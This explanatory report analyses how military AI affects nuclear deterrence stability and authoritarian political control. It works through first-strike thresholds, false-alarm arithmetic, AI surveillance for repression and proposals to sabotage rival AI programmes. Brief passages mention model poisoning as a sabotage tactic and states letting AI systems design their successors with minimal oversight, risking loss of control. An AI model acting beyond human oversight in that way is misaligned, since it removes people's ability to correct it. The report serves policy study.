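# Military AI, Deterrence Stability and Political Control

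## Deterrence, political control and the uses of AI

Military AI is software that does work in armed forces that used to need a trained person, such as identifying objects in satellite images, sorting warning data, drafting plans and guiding weapons. Armed forces buy it because they expect faster intelligence, better warning and more accurate fire. Tools that find hidden things, forecast events and act with fewer people could also change nuclear deterrence and domestic political control. Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking each other largely because each expects ruinous retaliation, and that expectation depends on weapons that an enemy cannot find or destroy. Governments, especially authoritarian ones, stay in power partly by finding and stopping opponents at home.

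### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *What Deters and Why*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, distinguish two kinds. In deterrence by denial, the defender builds up enough strength that an attack would probably fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm greater than any gain, and that harm may fall far from the place under attack. For example, the United States could try to convince China that it would lose a war over Taiwan (denial), or that even a victory would do China more harm than good (punishment), as Brookings' *Taiwan and the dangerous illogic of deterrence by denial* explains.

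Some classic theorists thought denial more persuasive than punishment. The strategist Glenn Snyder, whom Mazarr and colleagues cite, argued in 1959 that an attacker can see the defences in place but has to guess whether the defender will carry out a threat. Between large nuclear powers, though, no defence can reliably stop a full missile attack, so they deter each other mainly by threatening punishment.

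Both forms of deterrence depend on what the potential attacker believes. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 despite powerful evidence that they would lose. Leaders who think war is coming anyway, or who fear losing power at home, may discount a threat that looks overwhelming to outsiders. Steps meant to deter can also look like preparations for attack and provoke a war. A new AI capability could therefore change an opponent's behaviour before anyone knows whether it works.

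### Second-strike forces and counterforce

Deterrence by nuclear punishment requires a state to be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage, which strategists call second-strike capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani described this capability as the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence because a first strike by either of two rivals would be suicidal as long as both have it. Second-strike capability depends more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on how many a state owns.

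Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued that contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run more risk. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington can press Moscow only so far on matters such as territory or the survival of the regime. In his view, AI would remove that limit if it took away a rival's ability to retaliate.

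The leaders of the United States, Russia and China reaffirmed at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words that go back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service. By then, no treaty capped US and Russian strategic forces, because New START had expired in February.

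States protect their retaliatory weapons in different ways. The United States spreads its own over three "legs", together called the triad, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes:

- Submarines carry missiles that are very hard to find at sea, which makes them the most survivable leg. In September 2022, under the treaty's counting rules, 220 submarine missiles carried 981 warheads.
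- Land-based missiles sit in hardened silos. There were 396 of them in the same count, with one warhead each, so an attacker would have to spend at least one warhead to destroy one.
- Bombers can fly forward where everyone sees them, as a signal in a crisis. The treaty counted 43 deployed bombers as one warhead each, though a bomber can carry up to 20 weapons.

The US nuclear triad arose partly because each of the armed services wanted a share of the arsenal. Only later did the Defense Department argue that the three legs compensated for each other's weaknesses. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry some missiles on large trucks, an option that Winter-Levy said American voters would not have tolerated.

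Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. South Asian Voices' *The New Era of Counterforce in South Asia* recounts that early bombers and missiles were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities. But by 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, could propose a "No Cities" policy of striking only military installations. Such a policy might spare civilians, but it also threatens the weapons the other side needs for retaliation.

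Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that nuclear deterrence rested for decades on arsenals being impossible to destroy in a first strike, and that technology is now eroding this protection. In the abstract for a talk at King's College London, Lieber identified the two defences at stake as hardening, which accurate weapons undercut, and concealment, which better remote sensing undercuts. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its own counterforce weapons, a recommendation contested even among people who agree that arsenals are becoming more vulnerable.

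Finding and destroying every weapon is only one way to defeat a second strike. Lalwani listed two more: disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate, and building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. AI could in principle help with all three.

Strategists disagree about how survivable an arsenal has to be, and whether partial progress would matter depends on the answer. The National Institute for Defense Studies' *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. If they are right, AI would have to be nearly perfect before it weakened deterrence. But if a state needs near-certainty that its weapons will survive, a modest improvement in an enemy's tracking could alarm it.

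### Stability, warning and command

First-strike stability is a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when it fears attack. It depends mainly on the two sides' forces. If striking first would spare a country much of the damage, each side has a reason to attack early and knows that the other does too. Theorists have modeled this incentive formally. Crisis stability is a broader concept, the likelihood that a confrontation does not grow into war through fear, haste or error. Two countries with undetectable submarines could have excellent first-strike stability and still blunder into war because an officer misreads a radar screen.

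The speed of missiles makes haste a real problem. A missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Procedure would use up part of that time, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have fewer than 10 minutes to take in the warning and decide. The president would decide alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* recounts that the National Security Council adopted that rule in 1948. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order.

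Launch on warning is a policy of retaliating when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its attraction is that missiles can be launched before they are destroyed in their silos. Critics point out that the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War, and that acting on one would have started a nuclear war. Defenders reply that a president can always wait, since submarines would probably survive, and that nobody would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. China seems to be moving towards this policy. The Pentagon assessed in December 2025 that Chinese radars and infrared satellites could support a counterstrike before the first incoming warhead detonates, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

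A state's nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which it warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. In the United States it includes an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Nuclear command and control must get a valid order through even during an attack and prevent any launch without one, and these requirements are in tension. For warning, the US system uses two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites, so that a fault in one does not by itself look like an attack.

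### Political control

Political control is a government's ability to prevent, detect and defeat challenges to its rule. *Political Control* (Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent, 2021), a review of political science research, classifies tactics by how violent they are and by whether they work through material means, such as money and bodily safety, or immaterial ones, such as beliefs and social ties. Arrest and torture are violent and material. Welfare payments that depend on obedience are material but nonviolent. Indoctrination and infiltration, in which the state enters local organisations and applies social pressure from inside, are both nonviolent and immaterial. Some tactics mix these categories. Tunisia under Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, for example, arrested the brothers of activists in hiding to force the activists into the open.

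Democracies also seek compliance, but the most intrusive tactics are found mostly in autocracies. Some research finds that political killings and political imprisonment have declined for decades, though other scholars dispute how these were measured. If the decline is real, governments now rely more on quieter methods, which depend heavily on information.

Two methods of political control recur in the debate about AI: preemptive repression and social engineering. Preemptive repression is action against suspected opponents before they organise or protest. Hassan and colleagues note that it often comes just before a date around which people might gather. It requires predicting who will cause trouble. Social engineering here means a state deliberately shaping what a population believes and does (in computer security, the phrase means tricking people into giving up access). It is much older than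 computers. On average, states expanded mass education nearly a century before their first transition to democracy, which fits the view that rulers valued schools partly as a way to make citizens compliant.

Dictators who rule by fear have trouble learning what their subjects think. Research on Syria under Bashar al-Assad describes a "silencing fear" that induced people to submit, but people who are afraid to speak also hide their views from the ruler. Loyal and furious citizens applaud equally loudly, and the harsher the penalty for dissent, the less their applause reveals. A ruler may therefore jail harmless people and make enemies of their families, or may miss a revolt until crowds have gathered. AI surveillance can help the ruler detect hidden dissent because it can draw on movements, purchases and private messages instead of what people tell officials, although people who know about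 the surveillance can learn to disguise those as well.

### What AI does abroad and at home

The relevant systems fall into four groups according to what they do.

Some AI systems recognise objects and faces. Winter-Levy described how machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, might combine sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to detect faint traces of a submarine that human analysts would miss. This promises a wider search with fewer analysts, and police want much the same from cameras. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein, 2019) reported that in 2018 a Malaysian security force partnered with the Chinese company Yitu to compare faces from officers' body cameras with a central database. The force's head called this a step forward for public security. When Singapore planned face-recognition cameras for its lampposts, privacy advocates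 warned that governments could use such technology to target political opponents.

A warning system can use AI to predict from radar, satellite and intelligence data whether an enemy is preparing an attack. Some analysts think AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point. Better warning would give leaders more time. A government can also use the same statistical methods to rank its own citizens by their estimated chance of joining a protest, which is the forecast it would need to repress dissent preemptively.

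Language models are AI systems, trained on text, that can answer questions, draft and reason. They have made the third group far more capable. A language model can serve as a decision-support system, software that assesses a situation or proposes options and leaves the decision to a person, which is useful to an officer with a thousand reports and ten minutes to assess them. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, said that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop". In 2019, Feldstein was already describing algorithms that searched social media for signs of opposition. A language model can also judge what a post means, including irony and allusion, and can write propaganda.

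Finally, AI can steer weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Autonomy appeals to navies because radio barely penetrates seawater, and because a vessel that needs no orders has no link for an enemy to cut. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear engine and a nuclear warhead. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia is the only state so far to express willingness to deploy fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems. Governments could also use autonomous drones at home to follow or attack crowds. Such drones would matter most to a ruler who doubts that soldiers will fire on their fellow citizens.

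Disarming a nuclear rival and repressing domestic opponents both require finding targets that hide. An AI system that misses some of them could be useless for a first strike but good enough for repression. An attacker has to find everything at once, since a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure, whereas a secret police force can miss many opponents and still break a movement. In both cases, the hiding side can use AI too. Underwater drones could imitate a submarine, and dissidents can generate false trails.

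### False alarms and the limits of the evidence

Warning officers and secret policemen also share the difficulty of looking for something rare. The following rule limits how believable an alarm can be.

P(real | alarm) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The left side is the probability that the threat is real, given that the alarm has gone off. The hit rate is the share of real threats that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger it. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats. The top of the fraction represents true alarms, and the bottom represents all alarms. When real threats are very rare, harmless cases are so numerous that a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones, even if the system catches nearly every real threat.

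The rule also explains why warning systems pair different sensors. If radar and infrared satellites err independently, a simultaneous false alarm on both is much rarer than a false alarm on either one. Software that merges the two streams could weaken this protection if a single flaw distorts both. The reassurance that nobody would take an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack rests on the tiny base rate of attacks in calm times. It is weakest in a crisis, when an attack is more likely and leaders already expect war. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or one's own judgement, adds to the danger by leading people to treat the alarm as conclusive.

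No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody knows the base rate of nuclear attack, and repressive governments hide their data on whom they watch and arrest. Researchers therefore rely on several kinds of partial evidence. Formal theory shows what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold. Technical assessments can establish what is physically possible, though the best sensors are secret. Experiments can isolate a cause, but students and language models in a simulated crisis don't face real stakes. Recent wars show how AI performs under real pressure, but the fighting is mostly conventional and the accounts often come from interested parties. Statistical studies of surveillance and protest cover real populations, but governments tend to put cameras where they already expect trouble, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Case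 reports and leaked documents give the most detail about repression, but researchers can't tell how typical those cases are. These methods have different weaknesses, so a conclusion supported by several of them deserves more confidence than one supported by a single method.

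## Theory: how AI changes the incentive to strike first

Around 1960, analysts at the RAND Corporation worked out the arithmetic of a nuclear first strike, which requires only three quantities. Most claims about AI and nuclear stability concern one of them.

### The first-strike inequality

Suppose a leader has to choose between attacking now and waiting. Let q be the chance, as the leader sees it, that the opponent will attack. Let L1 be the loss the leader's country would suffer after striking first, from whatever weapons the opponent had left. Let L2 be its loss if the opponent struck first. Peace counts as zero. Attacking costs L1 for certain. Waiting costs L2 with probability q and otherwise nothing, so its expected loss is q × L2. Attacking is the cheaper choice when q × L2 is greater than L1, or

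q > L1/L2

If L1 is 80 and L2 is 100, the threshold is 0.8, and the leader would have to be more than 80% sure of an attack before striking first made sense. Suppose AI then finds more of the opponent's hidden launchers. Fewer would survive to retaliate, so L1 falls to 20 and the threshold to 0.2. Striking first would now make sense to a leader who was only 25% sure of an attack, even though the opponent has done nothing more threatening than before.

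*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) calls this threshold the "critical risk". It also includes the loss a country suffers without nuclear war, L0, which could come from a limited war, lost allies or an uprising at home. The threshold then becomes (L1 − L0)/(L2 − L0). With L1 at 80 and L2 at 100, an L0 of 50 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. With L1 at 20, an L0 of 20 lowers it to zero. AI that wins conventional wars quickly could therefore push a losing nuclear power towards a first strike, even if the AI never locates any of that country's missiles.

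Ellsberg applied the framework to a proposal to base unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack would have destroyed most of them, so they would have added little to retaliation and been useful mainly in an American first strike. They would have lowered America's L1 and raised the Soviet Union's L2, reducing the threshold on both sides. An AI system that tracks mobile launchers is similar in that it is most useful to whoever attacks first. If it raises L2 from 100 to 160 for the country whose launchers it tracks, while that country's L1 stays at 80, that country's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

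A threshold of 0.2 is still far above any sensible estimate of q on an ordinary day. On a scale where 100 stands for national devastation, a loss of 20 could mean several destroyed cities. The inequality therefore gives little reason to think that better tracking would tempt a state to attack outside a crisis. It implies that the danger arises during a crisis, when q has already risen.

Fear is only one motive, and a state might also attack for gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize would have to be:

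V = (I + (1 − π) × D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of mounting the strike. If D is 100 and we ignore I, the prize would have to be worth 900, or nine times the damage from retaliation, to justify a strike with a 10% chance of success. At 50% it would have to be worth 100, at 90% about 11, and at 99% about 1. Most of the protection is therefore gone once a strike is 90% reliable, though the attacker would still need a prize worth a ninth of the damage from retaliation. Strategists who think a small chance of retaliation deters strongly would say that few prizes are that large.

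### Fear that feeds on itself

The inequality treats q as given, but in practice each side's q depends on its guess about the other's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether fears of attack could compound through a "multiplier" effect even between two rational players. He pictured a householder who meets a burglar downstairs. Each may shoot because he thinks the other, out of the same fear, is about to shoot.

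In a later version of the analysis, Schelling (1980) found no spiral as long as both sides calculate coolly and know each other's odds of attacking irrationally. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, falling victim to one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both still do best by waiting. The risk lowers their expected payoff from 1 to 0.64, but knowing about it doesn't make either side more likely to attack. If one side's chance rises to 80%, the other attacks to forestall it, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. War becomes certain in this way once either side's chance exceeds 50%, but until then the risk stays at its initial level.

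A spiral does appear when fear makes a side more likely to attack by mistake. Both people and warning systems can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that fears attack tells its officers to act on less evidence, which raises the chance that a false alarm will set off an attack. Its opponent knows this and lowers its own standard of evidence in turn.

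In a simplified version, each side's q equals a starting fear of 0.05 plus a fraction k of the other side's q. The two sides settle at 0.05/(1 − k), which is 0.10 if k is 0.5 and 0.25 if k is 0.8. A q of 0.25 is enough for war if the threshold is 0.2, but not if it is 0.8. If k reaches 1, the fears never settle. AI could raise k by letting each side's forces react to the other's alerts within minutes, before the two sides have spoken. Exposed launchers and fast reactions are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

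Schelling saw little hope for a treaty on the settings of warning systems, because the important setting is a rule about how much evidence to demand, and outsiders can't see it. They can't see such a rule in software either. He preferred steps that the other side could observe, such as reducing one's own ability to launch a surprise attack or even paying to improve the opponent's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. He also warned that a technical improvement can backfire, because a system that gives fewer false alarms at a given sensitivity can lead both sides to choose settings that produce more of them.

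### What an alarm is worth

The base-rate rule shows how far a single alarm should move q. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless cases. In calm times, perhaps one case in 100,000 is a real attack. Over 100,000 cases, the system will almost certainly catch that attack, but it will also give about 100 false alarms, so an alarm is real about 1% of the time. In a severe crisis, the prior chance of attack might be 1 in 100. Then 100,000 cases would include 1,000 attacks. The system would catch 990 of them and give 99 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 91% of the time.

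| Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | about 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | about 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | about 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | about 99% |

Raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change these figures. To make alarms more trustworthy, AI would mainly have to reduce false ones, and even after a tenfold reduction, ten out of eleven peacetime alarms would still be false.

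The chance that the alarm is real becomes the leader's new q. With a threshold of 0.8, the alarm tips the balance only if the leader already put the chance of attack above about 1 in 250. With a threshold of 0.2, about 1 in 4,000 is enough. So exposing an opponent's launchers also makes the attacker's own false alarms more dangerous. (This applies most directly to alarms about an attack in preparation. Once missiles are in the air, launching can save only the weapons they are aimed at, and the case for waiting is stronger.)

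Better warning is stabilising on balance, but it has a drawback that its advocates rarely mention, which is that the false alarms that remain are more convincing. In the crisis case, officers with the improved system would be 99% sure that an alarm was real, and they would be wrong 1% of the time. They also couldn't be confident of the error rates. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train such software on simulated attacks, since there is no large collection of real ones. If the false-alarm rate were really 1% when everyone believed it was 0.1%, officers would be nearly certain that a crisis alarm was real when the chance was only about 50%.

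Extra time may help more than a better sensor. Suppose an alarm sounds in calm times, when the chance that it signals a real attack is 1%, and the officers can check a second system that is just as accurate and fails for unrelated reasons. The chance of a real attack drops to about 1 in 10,000 if the second system detects nothing, and rises to about 91% if it also detects an attack. AI that recognises an enemy launch sooner gives officers time for that check, but the benefit is lost if doctrine uses the saved minutes to launch their own missiles sooner.

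Language models can also produce false alarms in written reports. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used one to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN story recounted in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026), but the finding was false. Ships with such cargo are very rare, so even a careful analyst's report of one would need checking against other evidence, and readers cannot judge a language model's false-alarm rate from how fluently it writes.

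### Exposure, retaliation and defence

Exposed forces are the most direct threat to stability in this model because they change the losses on both sides at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once AI made disarming attacks more feasible, all nuclear powers would have to assume a higher risk of losing their forces. The model depends on what governments believe, so a government that thinks its launchers are exposed has a higher L2 and a lower threshold, whether or not an attacker could actually find its submarines.

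Horowitz doubts that AI would let an attacker locate mobile launchers well enough to attack them. The attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers would have moved by the time the weapons arrived. Knowing where most launchers were an hour ago lowers L1 in the inequality very little.

AI can also make retaliation more certain, which raises the opponent's L1 and therefore its threshold. Decoys and better concealment do this at little risk. Uncrewed submarines or bombers that stay out for months would do it too, and Horowitz notes that they might appeal most to countries with few weapons. The danger is that nobody on board could make a judgement call in a crisis. The safest way to raise the threshold is still to protect retaliatory weapons by measures that don't improve one's own first strike, as Ellsberg recommended.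 He listed Polaris submarines, airborne alert, and hardened or mobile missiles.

Defence by denial can reduce or increase the incentive to strike first. AI-guided interceptors around missile silos protect the ability to retaliate, which raises the attacker's L1. The same interceptors around cities lower the defender's own L1, because they might stop the few enemy missiles that survived its first strike. An opponent who sees them being built can't tell whether they are meant to stop an enemy's first strike or retaliation for the owner's. The effect of conventional denial is easier to judge. If swarms of cheap drones would make an invasion fail, a war in which one side faces a ruinous L0 is less likely.

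### Speed, delegation and opacity

Faster conventional war leaves less time to check alarms, and the prospect of it can change nuclear policy before a war begins. A government that expects to lose its command system within minutes may adopt launch on warning, or give field commanders the authority to fire. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgement. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that commanders would choose from software-generated options and overlook solutions that only a person would think of. He proposes that nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

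Handing the launch decision to a machine fixes the launch threshold in advance. This makes retaliation more credible, since killing the leadership no longer prevents it, and so it raises the opponent's L1. But it also means that any false alarm that passes the preset test starts a war. Whether automation is worth that risk depends on the false-alarm rate, which nobody can measure well. Most leaders also want to control escalation themselves, which gives them another reason to refuse. Full automation is easier to rule out than automated assessment of early-warning data. Herbert Lin of Stanford, whom the Modern War Institute cites, observes that it is often unclear whether promises to keep a human "in the loop" cover that assessment. A president could make the final decision alone but base it on a q supplied by software.

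It is harder to tell whether opacity makes a first strike more or less likely. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that its AI has found most of the launchers (L1 = 20) and that decoys have fooled it (L1 = 80). Its expected L1 is 50 and its threshold is 0.5, which is safer than if it were sure of success. A cautious leader would set a still higher threshold. But the defender doesn't know what the attacker's AI has found either, and may fear the worst. Edward Geist, who has written a book on deterrence under uncertainty, thinks that a world dominated by deception looks incompatible with strategic stability as Westerners have usually understood it, yet finds it "far from obvious" what the consequences would be. Without knowing how each government handles doubt, we can't tell from the model whether the attacker's restraint or the defender's fear would have the larger effect.

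### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz, who ran a Pentagon office for emerging capabilities until 2024, predicts that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more probable. A confident state gains little from an automated trigger and would bear the full risk of an accident, but a state that fears a first strike could disarm it might accept that risk.

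The known cases fit Horowitz's claim, which he calls an empirical question. Senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. North Korea declared in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command would trigger an automatic nuclear strike, according to the Modern War Institute. Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate. But only a handful of states have nuclear weapons, and the cases have other explanations. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers, and Russia and North Korea are both autocracies.

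If he is right, better tracking would both lower the first-strike threshold directly and weaken the confidence that keeps states from automating. A country that reduced a rival's confidence might therefore make that rival quicker to strike.

Horowitz also expects the risk to change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, when automation bias is at its worst. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match the technology's performance. He thinks slightly too much distrust may be healthy for missile warning.

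For now, nuclear uses of AI seem to be a low priority in Washington. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) finds that such work is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. This work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but the department is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The department used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran. In the near term, AI is therefore more likely to affect nuclear risk through the pace and outcome of conventional wars than through a direct role in launching nuclear weapons.

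### Attacking a rival's AI programme

The logic of striking first also applies to AI projects themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. States would therefore threaten to sabotage such projects, and the paper proposes turning these threats into a system of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a regime of this kind may be the default, and describes a ladder of escalation that runs from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains.

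A variant of the inequality shows what the proposal depends on. Let r be the chance that the rival's programme would lead to disaster for the attacker, LD the loss if it did, LA the cost of attacking, retaliation included, and s the chance that the attack stops the programme. Attacking pays if

r > LA/(s × LD)

With LD at 100, a covert cyberattack that works half the time, at a loss to the attacker of 10, is worthwhile if r is above 0.2. A bombing campaign that works 90% of the time, at a loss of 80 including the risk of nuclear war, is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.89. MAIM is therefore plausible to the extent that sabotage works with little loss to the attacker.

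Critics doubt that the plan would work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) sets out RAND's response, and Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The critics argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about the rival's progress would be too poor to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. They expect each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia.

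Observation is the proposal's weakest point. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and the Modern War Institute expects no comparable evidence of the first superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. In the model, poor observation means that states have to guess r, and the base-rate problem returns, with false alarms now coming from harmless data centres instead of harmless radar tracks.

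In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics who object that governments would lack the foresight to act in time. They reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, and neither do cyber commands to prepare attacks on data centres. They also argue that if a state gave its AI systems broad licence to design their successors with minimal human oversight, everyone should be alarmed, including that state's allies, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Such delegation is a more definite trigger than "superintelligence", though a rival would still have to detect it inside a company's servers.

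A deeper disagreement concerns the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mazarr objects that the Cold War was stable because neither side could strike first successfully, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason why a secure second strike might not stabilise AI competition as it did nuclear competition. The ability to retaliate makes waiting safe, but if the winner of the AI race would dominate in every field, the loser would be unable to retaliate. Mazarr doubts that the winner would gain such dominance, because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and through many small steps. He would rather have the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI programmes while they disperse and harden their own.

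A country whose nuclear forces can still retaliate has less to fear from a rival's lead in AI, so LD is smaller and a preventive attack is harder to justify. If AI could find and disarm those forces, the case for sabotage would be much stronger.

### Numbers nobody has measured

Ellsberg described his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". The losses (80 and 20) and priors (1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100) used above are illustrative. No one has measured how many launchers a given AI system would find, and if L1 were 40 instead of 20, the threshold would double. Horowitz finds logical arguments on both sides but no empirical evidence to decide between them.

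Governments also don't behave much like the leader in the model. Ellsberg listed several ways deterrence could fail even when the calculated payoff from waiting was higher: one side might misjudge the other's estimates, circumstances might shift suddenly, or the attack might be impulsive or unauthorised. He therefore wanted waiting to look better by a wide margin. Schelling noted that when a group decides by vote, the chance of an attack can depend on who is absent that day. The model's leader also gives no weight to the people an attack would kill on the other side. A real leader might refuse to kill millions on a 25% suspicion, whatever the model's threshold.

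## Technical assessments: whether AI can find and disarm nuclear forces

Because the best sensors are secret, public analysts can't say how many submarines or launchers an AI system would find. They can, however, work out what a disarming strike would require and whether known physics and affordable equipment would allow it. The strike fails if any one requirement can't be met, but even if all of them look feasible, it might still fail for reasons that only secret data would reveal.

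Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article for AI Frontiers, lists what an attacker would have to achieve. Five of the requirements are physical, and the attacker has to meet them all at practically the same time:

- Find and destroy the submarines at sea.
- Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
- Hit the silos. The attacker knows where they are, but only a near-direct hit reliably destroys one.
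- Defeat launch on warning, so that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive.
- Intercept whatever survives.

The sixth requirement is political, since leaders would have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all.

### The arithmetic of finding everything

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker tracks each of them 90% of the time. If success with one has no bearing on success with the others, the chance of tracking all ten at once is

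0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

About two times in three, then, at least one submarine escapes. To have a 95% chance of tracking all ten at once, the attacker would have to track each one about 99.5% of the time, because 0.995^10 ≈ 0.95. Larger forces are harder to track completely. If there were 100 mobile launchers and the attacker tracked each one 99% of the time, it would have all of them located only 37% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require tracking each launcher about 99.95% of the time.

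By the same arithmetic, raising the tracking rate from 90% to 99% increases the chance of finding all ten submarines from 35% to 90%. A navy could therefore lose little safety over years of improvement in an enemy's sensors, then lose most of its protection as the tracking rate rises by the last few percentage points.

Real detections aren't independent. Suppose all ten submarines leave a wake that radar can detect only in calm seas, and the seas are calm nine days in ten. The attacker then tracks all ten 90% of the time and none of them otherwise. If each submarine had the same 90% chance of being found, but independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten would be only 35%. The chance of finding all ten can't exceed 90%, because it can't be higher than the chance of finding a given one. An attacker who can observe the weather can also wait for calm seas.

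A shared cause of failure is much worse for the attacker if it is hidden. Decoys may have fooled the software that classifies every contact, or the defender may be saving a jammer for wartime. If the chance of such a flaw is 5%, the attacker can never be more than 95% confident of success, even with sensors that otherwise work perfectly. As with warning systems, extra sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. An attacker could practise tracking in peacetime, but as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, it couldn't test a strike on every submarine at once.

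### Submarines

AI could help most in finding submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, doubts that this would be enough. Sonar is still the main way to find submarines, and it is becoming less effective as submarines get quieter and the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other.

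Searching for a moving target is also slower than it looks, because the submarine can slip into water that the searcher has already covered. If T is the time one complete sweep of the area would take, the chance of having found the submarine by time t is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Reaching a 95% chance of finding the submarine takes about three times as long as a single sweep, and reaching 99% takes more than four times as long. This assumes the submarine moves at random and does not try to evade.

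False alarms set a harder limit, because a wide search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100 phantom contacts, and tracking software can link these into a plausible course. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. AI may reduce false alarms by recognising patterns in noise, but it can't recover a signal that never reached the sensor.

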